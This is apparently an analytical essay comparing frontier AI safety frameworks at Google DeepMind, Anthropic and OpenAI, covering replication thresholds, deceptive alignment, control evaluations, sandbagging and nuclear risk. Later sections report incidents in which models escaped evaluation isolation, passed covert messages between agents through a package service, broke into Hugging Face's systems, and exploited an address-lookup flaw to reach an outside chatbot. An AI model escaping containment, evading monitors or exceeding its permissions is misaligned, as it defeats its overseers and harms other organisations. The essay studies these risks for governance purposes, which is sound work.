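Google DeepMind had aimed to fully implement version 1.0 of its framework by early 2025. On 4 February 2025 it published version 2.0, which dropped the autonomy level in version 1.0, along with the whole autonomy domain, at about the time the level would have taken full effect. The change log in the current framework gives the date of version 2.0 but doesn't describe what changed.

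In its place, Google DeepMind introduced a domain called deceptive alignment, with two levels of "instrumental reasoning", meaning the ability to work out which steps would serve a goal. A model reached Level 1 if it understood its own situation and could evade basic oversight well enough that, without further safeguards, Google could not rule out its "significantly undermining human control". The safeguard Google proposed for Level 1 was an automated monitor that reads the model's written reasoning when the stakes are high. A model reached Level 2 when such a monitor was no longer enough. Google listed continuing research for Level 2 but no safeguard.

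Google also described how a developer should show that its safeguards work. The developer would first argue that the model had not reached Level 1 and so could not substantially undermine control. Once that argument failed, the developer would have to show that monitoring could catch the model even if it were trying to do harm. Staff would check this with "control evaluations", in which they attack the safeguards as a hostile model might.

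The instrumental reasoning levels measure something different from the old autonomy CCL. A model that openly ran a web-design business, rented servers with the income and filled them with copies of itself, all with its owner's approval, would have reached the autonomy CCL even if it had no skill at stealth. But a model could reach Level 1 by quietly planting flaws in Google's software, without making a single copy of itself. Google had also shifted its concern from people who misuse a model, the subject of the autonomy domain, to a model that works against people, the subject of deceptive alignment. A criminal who deliberately launches a self-copying model falls under neither instrumental reasoning level, though the cyber or weapons levels would apply if the copies were skilled enough in those areas.

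In version 3.1 of its framework, published in April 2026, Google merged the misalignment and machine learning research and development domains. Google reasoned that models that speed up AI research can worsen several other risks at once, including misuse and misalignment, and may reduce society's ability to manage them. The merged domain has a lower tier for stealth and an upper tier for AI research.

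The lower tier is the Stealth and Situational Awareness Tracked Capability Level (TCL), which Google defines in almost the same words as Level 1 of instrumental reasoning. Level 1 was a CCL in version 2.0, so the threshold now has a lower status. Level 2, which covered models that can evade a monitor, has no successor.

In exchange, Google now promises to assess the remaining risk periodically once a model reaches the threshold. An internal governance body must judge that risk acceptable before Google releases the model externally or puts it to "high-risk" uses inside the company, such as automating AI research or building security systems. This improves on version 3.0, which had no such rule for misalignment. But Google can also accept a model, however stealthy, if it judges the model very unlikely to have harmful propensities. A model that is good at stealth might hide such propensities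 from its testers, so this is a weak argument unless Google has evidence that does not depend on the model's behaviour in tests.

The upper tier has two CCLs. A model reaches the first when Google has used it to accelerate AI development and progress has become substantially faster than historical rates. A model reaches the second when it can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost. For the first level, version 2.0 gave the example of doubling the 2020–2024 rate and included models that could cause such a speed-up. The current wording gives no number and counts only acceleration that has already happened. Google recommends Security Level 3 for the first CCL and Level 4 for the second, above the Level 2+ it recommends for weapons, hacking and manipulation.

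This arrangement ties severe harm from misalignment to skill in AI research. A model with exceptional stealth but modest research ability would stay in the lower tier, even if a bank or government gave it control of important systems. Little about replication remains except Google's remark that security measures also protect against a model "exfiltrating itself".

### Anthropic's move from replication to AI research

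Anthropic had already replaced its replication threshold with a "checkpoint" in version 2.0 of its policy, published in October 2024. A model would reach the checkpoint when it could complete a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Anthropic would then test the model further, reconsider its list of thresholds, and aim to have ASL-3 security in place or nearly so. The first policy would have made the safeguards compulsory.

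A model would reach the new AI research threshold if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, or dramatically accelerate the growth of AI capabilities. Anthropic regarded the software checkpoint as an early sign of this ability and of others that might deserve similar attention, such as replication.

According to the change log in the latest version of its policy, Anthropic made replication a trigger in 2023 because it wanted some threshold while it learned more about the threats. It later concluded that these abilities, at the levels it first considered, did not call for ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic also disclosed that it had changed its tests before it changed the policy. In its most recent evaluations under the old policy, it had replaced the original "placeholder" autonomy tasks with others that it thought better measured two-to-eight-hour work.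 It acknowledged that the old policy could be read as requiring a formal amendment first.

Anthropic's argument that replication in the lab was too low a bar for expensive safeguards is reasonable. Anthropic also gave up a higher level it had sketched in 2023, for models that could survive in the real world indefinitely, and its reasons for dropping the first level do not apply to that one. It promised to consider further risks once a model reached the checkpoint, but the thresholds it added in March 2025 concerned weapons and AI research, not replication.

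By February 2026, Anthropic was also having trouble applying the AI research threshold. It determined that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate an entry-level researcher's work, but said that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and required more subjective judgement than it liked. It therefore published a report on the risk that the model would commit sabotage. The report covers replication only as one of several routes to disaster, in which the model copies itself out and operates independently.

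Two weeks later, Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. The current version, 3.4, has no threshold for replication. Its closest category is "misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings", which covers models that people rely on heavily, that have access to sensitive assets, and that could irreversibly raise the odds of a later global catastrophe through sabotage. Anthropic thinks the danger will at first be greatest inside AI companies, where a model could influence how its successors are trained or tamper with the evidence about their safety. A model in that position can do more damage by staying there than by escaping.

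Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists this danger as "Autonomy threat model 1". The company argues that its models probably lack strong covert abilities, that it would very likely have noticed severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour, and that its safeguards would probably catch lesser forms. It acknowledges, among other limitations, that models may have stronger covert abilities and recognize tests more often than it believes. The argument also gives some reassurance about replication, because a model that cannot act covertly will struggle to smuggle out its own weights. It gives less reassurance if someone steals the weights.

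Automated R&D also came out of the old autonomy category. Anthropic's threshold for it would now be met in either of two cases. In the first, its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. In the second, AI progress has doubled in speed, automation is a plausible major cause, and the trend seems likely to lead to still greater acceleration. Doubling means two years of progress in one, so if AI development normally becomes nine times more effective in a year, it would become about 81 times more effective, because the gains multiply. Anthropic has revised the definition twice since February and admits that it has been hard to put into practice.

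In November 2026, Anthropic decided that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a filing of 10 November in which the company bases this decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier, Anthropic had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had found it plausible that the models of mid-July had crossed an early warning threshold, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

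This supports Anthropic's choice of priorities in 2024. The company expected that models would become dangerous through their ability to do AI research before they could escape and replicate on their own, and it now reports having reached the research threshold. But this doesn't show that a replication threshold was unnecessary. A laboratory whose models do much of its research gives them more access to its computers and probably produces more capable successors sooner, and both would make an escape easier.

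### What replication tests measure

Testers have to break autonomous replication into steps, because a realistic test of the whole process could cause the accident they want to prevent. They score a model on one step at a time, either in a contained simulation of the outside world or through a supervised account with a real service.

In 2024, OpenAI tested GPT-4o on a set of replication tasks using tools from METR. The model completed some of the smaller steps but never finished a task in 100 trials. At about the same time, Google DeepMind was developing ways to estimate how close a model was to succeeding at a task it still failed, as Dragan and colleagues described. It also asked professional forecasters to predict when models would succeed. A pass-or-fail score can stay at zero for years and then jump, so measuring partial progress gives more warning.

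Britain's AI Security Institute published the most systematic test of autonomous replication, RepliBench, in April 2025, a week after OpenAI demoted replication. Its 86 tasks, grouped into 20 families, test whether a model can obtain resources, copy out model weights, install them on new computers, and stay there for a long time. Of the five leading models the institute tested, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, with a success rate above 50% in 15 of the 20 families, and in 9 when the institute used only the hardest versions of the tasks.

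The models could rent servers from cloud companies, write self-spreading programs, and copy out model weights that had only simple protection. They struggled to pass identity checks at financial and cloud companies, and to set up copies that ran reliably. The institute concluded that they posed no credible threat of replication yet, but that the ability could soon emerge if models improved in these areas or had human help.

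The 50% figure is less alarming than it sounds, partly because the institute counted a task as solved if the model succeeded at least once in ten attempts. A model with a 7% chance of success on each attempt would pass that test slightly more than half the time. Completing every step of replication in sequence is also much harder than completing any one of them. If replication took eight steps and a model succeeded at each 80% of the time, it would complete all eight in only 17% of attempts.

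On the other hand, a replicating model might not need a high success rate. If a thousand copies try and 17% succeed, 170 survive to try again. The outcome then depends on how many failures defenders notice and how quickly they respond, and tests like these don't include defenders.

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 put success on the institute's replication tests at about 5% for 2023 models and 60% for 2025 models. These results are now old, and a model like Astra would presumably do much better on any step that involves breaking into computers or configuring them. Identity checks are a different kind of obstacle, because a bank can require customers to appear in person.

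These numbers also weaken the case that replication is too hard to measure. The tests are imperfect proxies, like those for biology, but RepliBench shows which steps a model can already do and which it cannot yet do. No persuasion test has provided as much information about elections.

### Whether replication should trigger safeguards by itself

The case against a separate threshold for autonomous replication is that copying is not harmful in itself. Companies run enormous numbers of copies of their models every day. A runaway copy that translated documents to pay for its servers would be a nuisance and perhaps a legal problem, but it wouldn't kill anyone. It becomes dangerous when it hacks, helps to build weapons or improves itself, and the frameworks already track those abilities. A model without them would also have to compete for work with newer and cheaper models from the big companies,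 so its income would tend to fall. On this view, replication multiplies other dangers, and companies should spend their limited testing time on those dangers.

This is a strong argument against a low threshold. By 2025, models could perform many of the component skills of replication, most of which are ordinary system administration. Requiring heavy safeguards at that point would have placed a large burden on developers while adding little safety. Anthropic's decision to drop its laboratory threshold looks right in hindsight.

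The argument is much weaker against a high threshold, for a model that could survive indefinitely in the real world. The safeguards in every tracked category assume that the developer still controls the model. A model that spreads by itself is beyond those safeguards, as a stolen one is, and beyond any that the company adds later after finding a mistake. The developer tested the model at release and judged its other abilities acceptable *with those safeguards in place*. Those test results also become less reliable over time, because anyone who obtains a copy can retrain it, give it better tools or connect it to other models.

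The argument that replication only multiplies other risks applies equally to AI Self-improvement, which does no direct harm either. OpenAI tracks self-improvement because of what it might lead to and because the company might lose the ability to keep up. Both reasons also apply to a replicating model that nobody can recall. OpenAI could fairly reply that runaway research would produce more powerful models, while runaway copying only produces more of the same one. That justifies giving self-improvement higher priority, but not leaving replication without any threshold.

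It is hard to say what a threshold for autonomous replication should trigger. Safeguards against misuse do little about a copy outside the developer's control. More useful measures would be strong security around the weights, limits on a model's unsupervised access to money and computing power, and arrangements with cloud companies to find and shut down unauthorized copies. Publishing the weights of a model that crosses the threshold would be the one step that no later safeguard could undo, so it most clearly needs its own rule.

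Anthropic's first policy came closest to a sensible division, distinguishing replication in the lab, which would require better security, from replication in the real world, which would require much more. The first level proved too cautious and Anthropic dropped it, but no company has written a proper version of the second. OpenAI could write one by adding a threshold to its Research Category and removing the condition about other tracked capabilities, so that a model able to survive on its own would meet it however the model paid for its servers.

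## OpenAI's Research Categories and the demotion of nuclear risk

In April 2025, OpenAI created a second list, the Research Categories, with five entries: autonomous replication, long-range autonomy, sandbagging, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological weapons. Fortune reported that some readers welcomed the list for its "stronger emphasis" on replication and on models that evade safeguards, although OpenAI had just lowered the status of replication. Whether the list does more than soften a removal depends on its rules and on what OpenAI has done under them since.

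### Entry, review and promotion

OpenAI describes two ways a capability can fall short of the five criteria for tracking and still qualify as a Research Category. Some risks need more research before anyone can measure them rigorously, which is roughly the company's view of nuclear weapons and replication. Other abilities do no direct harm but could weaken the safeguards that the Tracked Categories rely on. Sandbagging, in which a model performs very differently in a test than in real use, is a clear example. Hiding a skill in biology does no harm in itself, but it makes the model's biology test results unreliable.

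OpenAI promises to develop threat models for its Research Categories, improve measurement, and publish summaries where feasible. It also promises to review the latest research on each Research Category periodically and give the results to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG). The SAG then considers whether the evidence justifies changing the company's internal practices or the framework, such as by making the category a Tracked Category. The SAG can only recommend these changes, as is the case with releases.

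OpenAI sets no interval between reviews, no minimum number of tests and no result that would force it to promote a category. It could keep these promises with anything from a large research programme to one person reading the new papers every other year.

### The five entries and their potential responses

OpenAI lists a "potential response" beside each entry.

| Research Category | What the model can do | Potential response |
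|---|---|---|
| Long-range Autonomy | Carry out a long series of actions, enough to complete a High-level threat such as a cyberattack, without human direction | If the model is High or Critical in any Tracked Category, require a safeguards report on misalignment |
| Sandbagging | Perform very differently in tests than in real use | Find a way of testing that overcomes this, or assume a cautious upper estimate of the model's ability |
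| Autonomous Replication and Adaptation | Survive and spread without human help | Make it a Tracked Category |
| Undermining Safeguards | Work against its own safeguards, for example by deceiving or colluding with the models that oversee it | If the model is High or Critical in any Tracked Category, require a case for the safeguards that holds up against this behaviour |
| Nuclear and Radiological | Help someone create a radiological threat, or help them create, speed up or gain access to a nuclear one undetected | Heighten safeguards in consultation with the US government |

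Long-range autonomy, sandbagging and undermining safeguards can still affect a release, because OpenAI's responses to them change how it handles a tracked risk. Suppose a model is rated High in biology and can run a laboratory's ordering system for a week without supervision. The rules for biology require strong security and protection against malicious users. The response to long-range autonomy would add a report on harm the model might do on its own initiative.

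OpenAI suggests five arguments for such a report. The model may be unable to carry out the harmful task alone. It may apply human values reliably in new situations, or follow instructions that rule out the harm. Human and AI overseers may catch the harm in time, or the model may lack the permissions it would need. The first argument is hard to use in this example because the model's ability to work alone prompted the report. OpenAI could argue instead that the ordering system rejects dangerous materials unless a person signs for them. If tests also showed that the model colluded with its overseers, the response for undermining safeguards would require OpenAI to show that monitoring still worked against a model trying to defeat it.

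Sandbagging affects the capability grade. Suppose staff take a score of 60% on a biology test as a sign that a model may be High, and a new model scores 45%. If experiments suggest that it could be holding back as much as 20 points, a cautious upper estimate is 65%, and staff should treat the model as if it had reached 60%.

It is unclear how binding any of this is. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that cybersecurity is the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment, which is correct for the rules on Tracked Categories. The Research Categories would extend the requirement to biology and AI self-improvement, but only as a potential response, and OpenAI doesn't say how long a model must be able to work alone before the response applies. OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra doesn't settle how binding the Research Categories are. OpenAI strengthened its protections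 against harmful hacking by Astra, whether caused by misuse or misalignment, but Astra's cybersecurity grade already called for both kinds of protection.

The entries for replication and nuclear weapons are not tied to a release in this way. A decision to strengthen nuclear safeguards depends on talks with the government, and no test result triggers those talks.

### OpenAI's reasons for demoting nuclear risk

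Before Britain's AI Safety Summit in 2023, OpenAI said it intended to track cybersecurity, CBRN, persuasion and autonomous replication. In the Beta framework, it gave chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons a single grade. In version 2, it divided them between the two lists.

OpenAI gave more reasons for demoting nuclear risk than for removing persuasion. Basic information about nuclear weapon design is public, but building a working weapon requires considerable classified expertise, specialized equipment, and fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that sustains a nuclear chain reaction. OpenAI concluded that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting because of the resources required and the legal controls on information and equipment.

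OpenAI did not say which of its five criteria nuclear risk fails. It is unlikely to be severity, since a nuclear explosion in a city would far exceed the threshold of thousands of deaths. The harm would also be immediate, and a bomb built by a small group with a chatbot's help would be new. The reasons OpenAI gave mainly concern whether the risk is measurable and plausible.

Secrecy makes nuclear risk hard to measure. To grade a model's answer about how to build a bomb, a tester has to know the right answer. In biology, an expert can often check a model's answer against published papers or try a harmless version in a laboratory. In nuclear weapons design, the right answer may be a state secret, which a company can't put in a test file. But government laboratories have the knowledge, so they could test a model themselves and tell the company only whether it had crossed a threshold. OpenAI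 said it would engage with US national security officials on how best to assess these risks.

The argument from physical barriers is weaker than it first appears, because a model can raise the risk without helping anyone obtain fissile material. Suppose a group has a 1 in 10,000 chance of obtaining enough fissile material and, if it succeeds, a 1 in 10 chance of turning it into a working bomb. Its overall chance is 1 in 100,000. A model that raised the second chance to 9 in 10 would raise the overall chance ninefold, to about 1 in 11,000. If the bomb would kill 100,000 people, expected deaths from each attempt would rise from one to nine. The barrier keeps the risk small, which is a good reason to put biology first, but it doesn't make the model's help harmless. OpenAI's own definition also includes help with gaining *access* to a nuclear threat, which might mean help in getting past the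 barrier.

These points don't apply well to radiological weapons. A "dirty bomb" uses ordinary explosives to scatter radioactive material, so it requires neither fissile material nor a secret design, and testers could probably study much of the threat without classified information. Its severity is in doubt, because such a device might kill few people, and its main cost would come from evacuation, decontamination and fear. Those costs could be very large in the centre of a major city, but might not reach the threshold of hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI calls nuclear and radiological risk "related but distinct" and will give priority to research on nuclear risk because it is probably much more severe. Radiological risk will therefore get less attention, although outsiders could measure it more easily.

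OpenAI also accepted imperfect measurement for chemical weapons, which it still tracks in the same category as biological weapons. It gives priority to its biological tests and uses them as indicators for the whole category because it considers biological threats potentially more severe. Biology tests are a poor measure of a model's knowledge of nerve agents and would be an even worse measure of its knowledge of nuclear weapons, so OpenAI could not simply have extended the arrangement to nuclear risk. But the chemical example shows that a risk can stay on the list, with its thresholds and release rules, without a full set of tests of its own.

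### What remained for nuclear and radiological weapons

OpenAI dropped the capability threshold for nuclear risk and the release rule attached to it, but kept its refusal training. It builds safeguards to stop its models from helping with high-risk questions about making weapons, and tests how well the models follow its refusal policies as part of its general safety process. It also promised to do the research required for every Research Category.

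As with political persuasion, a refusal rate doesn't measure what the model could provide if someone got past its refusals. A failure rate of one in a thousand hardly matters if the model knows little that would help, but it might be unacceptable if the model could correct a serious mistake in a weapon design.

Google and Anthropic have moved in different directions. Google DeepMind expanded its biosecurity domain to CBRN in February 2025, two months before OpenAI demoted nuclear risk. Google's Critical Capability Level for CBRN concerns help for people with low to medium resources. Few of them could obtain fissile material, so the level may have little practical effect on the risk of nuclear bombs. The lower Tracked Capability Level suits a dirty bomb better.

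Anthropic has replaced its CBRN threshold with two that cover only chemical and biological weapons, so Google is the only one of the three companies that still has a nuclear capability threshold. In August 2025, however, Anthropic announced a classifier that separates worrying nuclear questions from harmless ones, which it had developed with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for US nuclear weapons. The classifier doesn't measure how much a model could help a weapons programme, but the partnership shows that a company and a government can work together on nuclear risk without publishing secrets.

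### Whether an unmeasured risk can ever qualify

The nuclear case suggests that OpenAI's criteria may be circular. A risk must be measurable to become a Tracked Category. Staff have the most reason to build tests for Tracked Categories, because they can't release a model without those tests. A risk that OpenAI doesn't track may therefore never get the tests that would make it measurable, and the lack of tests is then a reason not to track it.

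OpenAI can reply that the Research Categories exist to break this circle, since it promises to invest in ways to measure the risks that lack them. The criterion also requires only that OpenAI *can* "construct or adopt" suitable tests, so it doesn't have to build them all itself. For replication, it could adopt the British AI Security Institute's RepliBench.

This is a fair answer in principle, but research without a deadline competes for staff time with tests that have one. A team with a model to release in three weeks will finish the biology evaluations before it starts on a better threat model for dirty bombs. A company could instead track a risk provisionally, with a rough threshold that it expects to change. OpenAI did this in the Beta, where it called most of its persuasion levels speculative, and Google does it with its "exploratory" level for harmful manipulation. Provisional tracking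 forces staff to run some test on each model, but a poor test can falsely reassure people and takes time from better ones.

This circularity is less of a problem for sandbagging and undermining safeguards. OpenAI studies these mainly because they interfere with its other tests and protections, so anyone responsible for a Tracked Category has a reason to work on them. The problem is most serious for nuclear weapons, because the people able to build a good test work for the government, so OpenAI cannot complete the research alone.

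### The record since April 2025

OpenAI had not promoted any of the five entries by December 2026. Its published work since April 2025 is uneven, and most of it concerns how models behave rather than which weapons they could help build.

The GPT-5 system card of August 2025 included an update on sandbagging as a Research Category, with work by the outside testers METR and Apollo Research. In June 2026, according to AI Brief's *OpenAI details deployment simulation for model-risk forecasting* (2026), OpenAI published a method that replays earlier conversations with a candidate model to estimate how it will behave after launch. Because the conversations are realistic, the model is less likely to recognize that it is being tested. This addresses an important cause of misleading results, but Apollo's later tests of Astra showed that the problem remains.

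The most useful evidence on long-range autonomy came from a failure. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes the limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. The model's persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions, and staff saw new kinds of failure that existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from those failures, and added monitoring that examines a whole sequence of actions rather than each step separately, then restored limited access. The Research Categories are meant to produce this kind of learning, although OpenAI found the problem by using the model, not by measuring the capability beforehand.

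Work on undermining safeguards includes the tests of deception in system cards and a 29 October 2026 post, listed on OpenAI's safety page, about how the company detects misalignment in frontier models. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would independently evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. OpenAI seems to have published much less on replication, and least on nuclear and radiological weapons.

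The SAG may have reviewed each entry and found too little evidence for a change, so the lack of promotions doesn't show that OpenAI neglected the list. But the framework doesn't require OpenAI to publish such reviews, so outsiders can't tell whether they took place. When OpenAI announced version 2, it promised to keep publishing its Preparedness findings with each frontier model, but the framework requires this only for the Tracked Categories.

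It is also unclear who at OpenAI is responsible for the Research Categories. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and divided its duties among other teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team. A spokesperson said the company had strong research leaders in cybersecurity, biological and chemical capabilities, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Those areas are the three Tracked Categories. OpenAI's alignment researchers probably cover sandbagging and the undermining of safeguards. The spokesperson did not mention anyone responsible for nuclear risk or replication, but may have left them out because the statement was a short reply to a journalist.

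### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's models displayed several of these abilities together in an accident during internal cybersecurity evaluations. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards so that staff could see the full extent of the models' abilities. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of the company's research infrastructure. They also broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers, although nobody had told them to target it.

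*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report from 日本時事新聞, explains that the main participant was a research model OpenAI did not plan to release. The models wrote files to an internal service for software packages to pass messages between agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart, and they reached the internet through the same service. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI learned of the break-in at Hugging Face a week after it happened.

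The hacking falls under cybersecurity, which OpenAI already tracked. But the models also carried out a long series of steps without human direction and worked around the controls on them, which fall under long-range autonomy and undermining safeguards. OpenAI had treated these as areas to study in preparation for future risks in April 2025, fifteen months before those abilities contributed to a real intrusion into another company.

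Promoting these categories earlier might not have prevented the breach. Most duties under the Preparedness Framework begin when OpenAI plans to release a model or use it widely inside the company. Before that, OpenAI applies the framework if its forecasts and threat models suggest that a model could pose a severe risk during development. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that the model that escaped was not being monitored because, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI had underestimated its capabilities.

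Better tests of long-range autonomy could have helped to correct that estimate, though they would have had to be run somewhere safe. Removing a model's refusals and giving it good tools makes a test more informative, but also makes a containment failure much more harmful. An evaluation environment therefore needs strong safeguards before anyone knows the model's grade.

### OpenAI's promise of a broader framework

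On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited the incident and early evidence about Astra's hacking ability, and concluded that the company needed a broader approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". OpenAI said the framework would evolve to combine monitoring, alignment and security across training and deployment.

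OpenAI had already changed its practice. It paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and feedback, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and put its largest planned run on hold. It also began to require monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every word fragment it produces and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power a model needs, so the change is probably not just for appearances.

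An early test of the new system came on 20 September, when an agent working on a training task found a flaw in the system that translates internet addresses and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but stopping the work took two and a half hours. In August, OpenAI had said that its teams should pause an activity if they could not rule out a serious breach within 30 minutes. If this alert was of the highest priority, the response took much longer than the 30-minute limit. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. It has since built a "Control Room" that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, though this does not reduce the time people take to decide to give the order.

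On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said OpenAI was working on a framework to codify the practices. On 18 November, *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's safeguards at three stages. During research, OpenAI relies mostly on isolation and monitoring. During internal use, it puts more weight on alignment and classifiers, alongside monitoring. After public release, it also investigates misuse.

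These documents are useful, but OpenAI does not seem to have published a new version of the Preparedness Framework by early December. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had reached a Critical threshold. The company had expected to update the framework before releasing Astra, but released the model in September under the April 2025 version. It had not made a binding promise to update the framework first, and it did delay parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its protections. But it had to work out its safeguards for a Critical model in separate publications, when the framework was supposed to have settled them in advance.

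The new approach also changes what it means for a risk to be on either list. OpenAI now monitors all use of frontier models in research and inside the company, whatever their grades, and tests their alignment before staff use them outside the isolated environment. Much of its work on long-range autonomy and undermining safeguards has become routine without OpenAI promoting either category. OpenAI therefore doesn't have to wait for a perfect threshold, and it is protected if staff misjudge a model's abilities. But until it writes these practices into the framework, it can relax them without an amendment. The SAG may review decisions at each stage, and a board committee oversees them, but the framework still sets no level of autonomy at which OpenAI must stop a release.

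OpenAI has proposed a similar approach for the industry. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes a plan in which developers would have to show that their safeguards work before they pass successive limits on general ability. The first check would be of how well people can monitor a model. Each limit would apply to every model that reached it, without anyone first having to decide which category of harm to track.

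These measures do little to address nuclear risk. Monitoring can catch a model that escapes or a user who asks for a weapon, but it can't show how much the model knows about building one. According to 日本時事新聞's summary of the November document, OpenAI's classifiers guard against hacking and biological weapons, and its investigators look for those two kinds of misuse, attempts to copy its models, and misconduct by the models. When OpenAI writes version 3, it will have a year of incidents and new tests to guide it on autonomy and safeguards, but it will still need the government's help to find out whether there is a nuclear risk to track.

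## Cyber operations at Anthropic, compared with OpenAI

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), published in October 2024, listed cyber operations as a risk that needed investigation but set no capability threshold for it. OpenAI created a similar list, its Research Categories, six months later. No later version of the RSP has set a cyber threshold. Anthropic nevertheless withheld a model from the public in April 2026, largely because of its hacking ability. OpenAI, which has tracked cybersecurity since 2023, faced much the same problem that August, but it had a written threshold and duty to halt development.

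### Anthropic's reasons for waiting

In version 2.2 of the policy, Anthropic described the cyber ability that concerned it as significantly enhancing or automating sophisticated, destructive cyberattacks. It did not set a threshold because it did not yet know what level of ability would require stronger safeguards, or which ones. It also thought stronger safeguards might be unnecessary, for example because defenders could use the same abilities. Meanwhile, it would consult experts, run specialized tests before or after release, and consider tiered access or phased releases for models with advanced hacking skills. Anthropic mentioned persuasion only in a footnote, as a risk it did not understand well enough to include in its commitments.

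The point about defenders applies more to hacking than to biology. In the same policy, Anthropic saw no clear reason to expect better defences to offset a model's help with CBRN weapons. A software company can use a model to find and fix a flaw before attackers exploit it, but nobody can protect a whole population against a new pathogen that quickly. This difference is a good reason to give defenders early access, but a weaker reason to have no cyber threshold, because Anthropic could have written a threshold that triggered a phased release.

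| RSP version | Treatment of cyber operations |
|---|---|
| 2.0 (October 2024) | Listed for investigation, without a threshold |
| 2.1 and 2.2 (March and May 2025) | The same |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | Not listed, and no investigation list |
| 3.1 to 3.4 (April to July 2026) | Not listed |

Anthropic gives no reason in version 3.0 for dropping the investigation list. The policy's high bar for catastrophic risk may partly explain the change, since Anthropic wants the policy to focus on the risks it prioritizes most. An attack that closed a country's banks for a week would be a disaster but might not meet that bar.

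Anthropic does assess hacking ability under a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, written to satisfy California's SB 53. Anthropic says this framework covers cyber offence and sorts models into tiers. It also sets a much lower bar for catastrophe, which can be a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion of damage. Anthropic describes the RSP as its view of best practice, even where that goes beyond the law, but the compliance framework covers cyberattacks more broadly.

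The RSP may still cover cyberattacks indirectly, through a recommendation that is not limited to biological or chemical weapons. Once a model meets the threshold for automated research and development, Anthropic recommends that its developer show that the model does not make any user, even one backed by a leading state, significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. Anthropic decided in November 2026 that it had met this threshold, so the recommendation now applies to its own models. But the recommendation is not binding, and the threshold is based on the pace of AI research rather than hacking skill.

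### The decision on Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic stopped listing cyber operations when Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. On the same day, it gave its staff an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, the model for which the listing was most needed. The timing may be a coincidence.

In the model's system card, Anthropic says that early signs in training pointed to very strong general abilities. It therefore held a 24-hour alignment review before widespread internal use, for the first time, to gain assurance that the model would not damage the company's own systems. In later tests, Anthropic found what it called a "striking leap" in hacking ability. The model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers on its own. Outside groups, including government organizations, also tested it for cyber risk.

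*Overview*, an online summary of the system card, reports that the model solved every exercise in Cybench, a set of hacking competition problems, and scored 0.83 on another test, CyberGym. The perfect Cybench score shows that the model is strong but not how strong, because a much better model would get the same score. The discoveries in real software were therefore more useful evidence.

On 7 April, Anthropic announced that it would not make the model generally available. It offered access to about 50 organizations that maintain important software, for cybersecurity work only, and called the arrangement Project Glasswing. According to the summary's page on *Project Glasswing*, classifiers monitored these partners for misuse but did not block their requests.

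Anthropic stated in a footnote to the system card that its decision to withhold the model "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". It had assessed the model in all four of the policy's categories and concluded that catastrophic risks remained low.

Readers disagreed about what the footnote meant. In the discussion of the LessWrong post *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier*, one interpretation was that the RSP had failed to control the release. A commenter replied that Anthropic might only mean that the danger was specific, rather than the kind that comes from an unexpectedly powerful general intelligence. The reply fits the system card better, but under either interpretation the RSP, Anthropic's main safety policy, did not cover the ability that the company considered too dangerous to release.

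A second dispute concerned a duty that the RSP did contain. When Anthropic publicly deploys a significantly more capable model, it must publish a discussion of how that model changes the company's risk assessment. *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos when required* argues that partners had access before the discussion appeared on 7 April. The objection holds only if access for selected partners counts as public deployment. It has some support, because Anthropic cited the duty in the system card for a model that only partners could use.

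### From restricted access to general release

Anthropic never meant the restriction to be permanent. The software developer Simon Willison quoted the company as writing that it first needed better safeguards to detect and block the most dangerous outputs, and would try them on a less risky Opus model. Willison found the security risks credible and thought it reasonable to give trusted teams extra time.

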